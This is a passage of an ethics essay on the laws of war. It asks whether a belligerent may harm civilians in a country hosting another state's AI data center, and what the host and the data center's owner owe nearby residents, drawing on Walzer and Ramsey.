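B might argue that H's people are not innocent bystanders. Their government chose to host the project, takes rent and investment from it, and spends some of the money on them. B would say they should accept some of the risk if they share the profits.

Philosophers call a person liable to a harm if he has done something that removes his right not to suffer it. A man who shoots at others is liable to defensive force. Receiving a benefit is a much weaker basis for liability. A retired teacher in Ohio whose pension fund owns Amazon shares may profit more from a Gulf data center than a cleaner in Abu Dhabi does, but nobody thinks that B may therefore damage the hospital the teacher uses.

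Few people in the UAE had any say in the decision. By most estimates the country has about 11 million residents, and nearly nine in ten are foreign nationals, who cannot vote. Citizens have only slightly more influence. At the last election, in 2023, citizens on a government-approved list chose half of the 40 members of the Federal National Council, which is largely an advisory body. An attack that pressured the Emirati government by hurting the public would mostly hurt foreigners, including Indians, Pakistanis and Filipinos.

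B could reply that foreign workers chose to come and can leave. In his discussion of sieges, Walzer holds that only the inhabitants' consent clears the defenders of blame for exposing them to danger. But many workers moved to the UAE before Iran had threatened a data center there. Leaving can also mean losing a home and the wages that support a family abroad, and it may be impossible once a war has closed the airports. Even residents who knew the risk and stayed did not agree to let B use them.

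The argument would be stronger in a democracy such as Ireland, where voters can remove a government that approves a data center. It would still not distinguish voters who supported the project from those who opposed it, and it would not apply to children. Walzer asks of civilians in a besieged city who refuse to surrender, "If they can be killed, who cannot be?"

Benefit matters more in deciding who should pay. If H's government knowingly earned money from computing that helped A commit aggression, it could reasonably owe some of that money to the victims. Officials and investors who made the decision could face sanctions on their own assets. These grounds for compensation and targeted sanctions don't justify shutting down a city's banks.

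### What does A owe the people around its data center?

Walzer holds that the Germans shared responsibility for the deaths of French civilians in Allied air raids on factories in occupied France, because Germany had conquered the country and turned its factories into targets. A is in a better position than Germany was, since H's government invited the project. But the government's consent does not show that the people next to the site accepted the danger, and A still helped create that danger.

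How much A owes depends on what A does there. If a company from A trains a commercial model, most of the blame for an unlawful attack belongs to B, and A's main duty is to pass on any warnings it receives. If A's air force runs targeting software on servers that a bank also uses, A has made an attack more likely and, in some circumstances, lawful. It should tell H's government about the military use and pay for measures that protect residents, such as separate buildings and backup systems for hospitals. If residents suffer losses anyway, A should help compensate them, including foreign workers who have since gone home.

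A may also be the one using H's people as hostages. If A's generals put their software in a commercial cloud because they expect B to hesitate to attack servers the hospital also uses, the patients are part of A's defence. In Ramsey's analogy, they are the babies tied to A's bumper. A can show that it isn't relying on the patients by moving its software to a separate site, even though B could more easily attack that site lawfully.

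None of this reduces what B owes the residents. When Germany invaded neutral Belgium in 1914, its chancellor admitted that this was wrong and promised to make it good after the war. Walzer doubts that Germany could have kept the promise once Belgian soldiers were dying. Offering to pay for the damage later does not give B permission to endanger H's people, and neither does A's failure to protect them.

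### Are neutral and allied populations different?

If H is an ally of A, its government has accepted some danger in return for protection. A then owes H's people the defence it promised, and cannot bargain away their safety to B as if the risk were only its own. If H is neutral, it has made no such exchange, and its policy was meant to keep its people out of other states' wars, so A has more reason to keep military work out of the country altogether.

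A soldier in an allied army may become a legitimate target if his country joins the war. Walzer argues that neutrality protects soldiers as well as civilians, because nobody has a right to force either into the fighting.

Whether the host is allied or neutral matters much less for its civilians. Walzer says that German civilians had the same rights in the Second World War as French ones, whatever anyone thought of their countries' causes. A data center technician in allied Poland has done no more to deserve being attacked than one in neutral Switzerland. B may have a better case for using force against Poland if Poland has joined an attack on B, but B owes both technicians the same care.
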